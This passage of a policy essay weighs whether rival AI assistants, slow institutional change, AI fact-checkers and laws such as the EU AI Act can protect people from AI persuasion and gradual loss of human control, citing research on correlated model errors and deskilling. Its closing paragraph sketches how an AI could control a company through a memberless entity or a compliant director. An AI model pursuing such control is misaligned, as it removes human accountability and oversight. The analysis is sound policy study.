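LeCun's remedy is competition. In early 2024 he told Perrigo, in *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, that if someone built a badly behaved AI, "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, as the police do with criminals. Perrigo objected that the police have a legal monopoly on force, which nobody would have if AI were freely available. LeCun now prefers to compare AI to the press, which is a better comparison for information. He says people need many AI assistants, just as they need many newspapers, because none is unbiased. Econlib likewise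 expected less danger if many people owned AI.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica worked out when rival sources reveal more of the truth. In an example from their earlier paper, a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. A truthful investigator who wants convictions gets 60 out of 100 defendants convicted, although only 30 are guilty. Suppose the defence now hires its own investigator, who wants as few convictions as possible and must also report truthfully.

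He retests the 60 people whom the judge was going to convict, using a test chosen to confirm the guilt of one and leave the other 59 in doubt. Of those 59, 29 are guilty, which is 49%, so the judge acquits them all and convicts only one person. The first investigator can respond by retesting the 59 and clearing one innocent person. Exactly half of the remaining 58 are guilty, so the judge convicts them all again.

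| Latest test | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Defendants the judge is certain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First investigator | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| Defence | 1 | 71 | 41 |
| First investigator again | 59 | 71 | 42 |
| Defence again | 2 | 72 | 43 |
| Neither can gain from another test | 30 | 100 | 100 |

Each reply must reveal the truth about somebody. As long as the judge is unsure about a group that includes both guilty and innocent people, one investigator can gain by testing that group again, so they stop only when she knows everything, even though neither wants the whole truth to come out. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the investigators choose their tests at the same time, each allowing for the other's choice, but the result is the same.

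Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can increase or reduce the information that people get. Rivals are certain to reveal at least as much as they would by colluding only if each source can add, on its own, anything that all the sources could reveal together. The defence investigator could do this because he knew whom the first test had flagged and could examine the same people again. If the prosecution alone could enter the laboratory, he couldn't re-examine them and the 60 convictions would stand.

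It also matters that the investigators have opposite aims, because two who both want convictions have no reason to go beyond the first one's test. The judge has to hear both sides and understand how each got its results.

AI assistants don't meet these conditions well. An assistant doesn't normally see what a competitor told the same user, so it can't reply unless the user pastes in the other answer. Most people asking whether to sign a lease will ask only once. Companies also compete for customers, who may prefer an assistant that agrees with them. In a 2010 study of American newspapers, Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that a paper's political slant followed its readers' politics much more closely than its owner's. Competition limited the owners' power, but it rewarded papers for telling readers what they already thought.

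### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Competition also fails to expose mistakes that all the competitors share. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice on 10% of questions. If three assistants make their mistakes independently, all three will be wrong on only 0.1% of questions, so a user who compares their answers will nearly always see a disagreement when one of them is wrong. But if half of each assistant's mistakes are the same because all three learned from the same source, they will all be wrong together on at least 5% of questions, fifty times as often. Adding a hundred more assistants that learned from that source would not bring the figure below 5%.

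In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Some of the difference is harmless, because people also find some wrong answers more tempting than others. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

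Models give similar answers even to open questions, which have no wrong answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. A company that switched suppliers would probably have got the same metaphor.

Other biases differ widely between models. Chinese models refuse political questions that Western models answer, and in the test on the midterm races, Grok nearly always picked Republicans while OpenAI's model nearly always picked Democrats. Models seem to differ most where a government or company has deliberately influenced them, or where they search different sources, and to resemble one another where nobody has chosen how they should behave. This is a problem for LeCun's argument, because rival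 assistants can expose biases that people already argue about but are much less useful against a bias nobody has thought to look for. For example, all the models that Laurito and colleagues tested preferred text by other models, so if one of them rejected an applicant for writing her own letter, the next might reject her too.

LeCun's own project would give many assistants a common origin. In April 2026 the AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry with LeCun as chief science adviser. Each country or institution would train a shared model on its own data and computers, and would pass on only the resulting changes to the model's adjustable numbers. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to their own language, values and politics. According to Maddyness, LeCun said at VivaTech that this was the only way to get a wide diversity of assistants. His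 reason is that most countries can't afford to build a leading model alone. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him at the UN.

A model that had learned from Moroccan and Jamaican archives would probably have fewer blind spots than one built in California. If the model is open, outsiders can also change what they dislike. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity took DeepSeek's downloadable R1 model, retrained it to answer questions that Chinese authorities censor, and published the result. But Perplexity knew what to look for. If the shared model had a flaw that none of its partners had noticed, hundreds of national assistants might inherit it, and their agreement would look like evidence that they were right.

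### How much time institutions give

If people can't count on rival machines to warn them, they may still have a long time to find out. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

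Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it, and both from the slow process of getting people and organisations to use those products well. Electric motors are the classic example of this delay. American factories could buy them in the 1880s but got most of the benefit only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt factories laid out around a single steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time supervising AI, and so to stay in control. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities for the alternatives, so someone could agree with them about the most likely future and still worry about premise 5.

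Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how powerful AI is becoming. They call it transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. Even if AI designs a new drug in a day, the clinical trial still takes years. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who want to keep every existing institution as it is. In their view, institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They consider resilience, a society's ability to absorb damage and recover, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

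Premise 5 looks weaker if they are right, because a change that takes forty years leaves time for elections, lawsuits and research. But AI advice can enter an institution more quickly than that. A politician can use a chatbot on a phone, without the purchasing, testing and staff training that a hospital needs to adopt an AI system. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he regularly asked chatbots for a second opinion, a practice that had begun without a vote in parliament or any change to ministry procedures.

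A slow change can also be harder to notice than a fast one, and gradual disempowerment is by definition slow. It is quite compatible with AI being a normal technology. Whether people recover depends on how long each step takes them. Suppose they need *N* years to notice that something is wrong, *A* years to agree on what to do and *R* years to rebuild what they need in order to manage without the system. If they lose the ability to rebuild after *T* years, they recover only if

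*N* + *A* + *R* < *T*.

If people take three years to notice a loss of control, two to agree on a response and four to rebuild, they need nine years in total. That is soon enough if rebuilding remains possible for twelve years, but too late if it remains possible for only seven. In practice, the rebuilding time *R* also grows while they wait, because officials who remember the old methods retire. If a tenth of those remaining retire each year, about half are left after seven years and an eighth after twenty.

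People can lose a skill long before they retire. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, though, people whose job is to supervise AI can lose the skill they need for it within months.

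For now, AI is easy to switch off. Maddyness reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models. The order annoyed customers and alarmed European governments, but no country stopped functioning. Resilience in Kapoor's sense would mean keeping AI easy to switch off, by measuring its effects early so that *N* is short, and by keeping enough trained people for *T* to be long.

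### AI that helps people check

AI could also help people notice mistakes sooner. It already talks some people out of conspiracy theories, and it can check claims far faster than any newsroom. In the first careful test of a chatbot as a fact-checker, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed Americans true and false political headlines, some with ChatGPT's verdict attached. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts didn't make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and they believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them.

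The researchers used an early version of ChatGPT, and current models would make fewer such errors. But the participants followed the model when it was wrong, and making the model more accurate doesn't solve that problem. It may make people more likely to accept the remaining errors, since they have more reason to trust a fact-checker that is nearly always right.

The social network X lets users attach corrections, called Community Notes, to misleading posts. Since July 2025 it has also allowed AI programs to write them, which speeds up the writing. People still rate the notes, and X publishes one only if users who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This check works only while enough people are willing to rate notes, and while they judge the notes themselves instead of asking an AI assistant which to approve.

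AI may also help people find out what they collectively think. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that reads a small group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement the whole group might support. The members criticise the draft and the system revises it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports that, in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. A government could use such a system to hear from far more citizens than it does now. But it would also be letting an AI tell people what they had agreed on, which is a form of control unless the members keep reading the drafts and rejecting the bad ones.

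### What existing rules cover

Harari's most practical proposal is to ban AI from posing as a human. He compares fake people to fake money, which governments outlaw because nobody could trust real money otherwise. The European Union has come close to such a ban. Since August 2026, its AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. An amendment that year postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but left this one in place. It also gave the makers of existing systems until December 2026 to put machine-readable marks on the text, pictures and sound they generate. Anyone who publishes AI-written text on matters of public interest must say so unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception would cover most newspaper articles.

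Disclosure addresses programs that pose as people in online arguments about subjects such as abortion, but catching those programs is harder. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, nobody stopped the AI accounts run by researchers from Zurich until the researchers told the moderators. Disclosure does almost nothing about the "oracle", because people who consult a chatbot already know it is one.

Knowing that an AI wrote a message doesn't make people much harder to persuade. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some that an AI expert had written the text, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2025), they report that 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but that the labels made no significant difference to how far people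 changed their minds. A duty to disclose protects people's right to know whom they are talking to, but it doesn't reduce the power to steer them.

The AI Act also prohibits AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause them significant harm. This could cover a chatbot that talked someone into giving away their savings, but probably not one that always mentioned the same three true facts about mortgages, because nobody could show which customers it had harmed.

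Some companies have set capability thresholds and committed to extra safeguards if a model crosses them. OpenAI's first such framework, from 2023, included persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category and said it would address the risk through its rules for how people may use its models. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in severe harm. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for makers of general-purpose AI also requires companies that sign it to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

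These thresholds would apply to a model that could talk a general into a coup. They cover severe harm from one model at a time, so they would miss a slight bias shared by several popular assistants, even if it moved more votes in total. The companies also run most of the tests themselves, as the petrol industry once did. An outside body could fill the gap fairly cheaply by asking all the main assistants the same few thousand questions every month and publishing where their answers leaned the same way.

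Harari's proposal for safety checks before release, modeled on drug approval, would go further. Econlib objected that it trusts the state too much, and compared it to the New Deal economist Rexford Tugwell's 1932 claim that somebody would have to foresee and argue for new industries before anyone could enter them. Drug trials work because doctors can compare patients who took the drug with patients who didn't. A persuasion test before release can catch a model that lies or manipulates in a single conversation, but not one that gradually makes people stop checking.

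He also wants states to refuse AI legal personhood, as Idaho did by law in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Refusing it keeps a human answerable when something goes wrong. It is also one of the few safeguards that are much easier to adopt now than later, since it would be hard to take property away from millions of AI systems that people had come to depend on.

But a law about who may own things can't determine who makes the decisions. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes a person could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's instructions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. An AI could control a company without that loophole if a human director signed whatever the AI proposed. The director would have the formal authority, and the arrangement would comply with the law.
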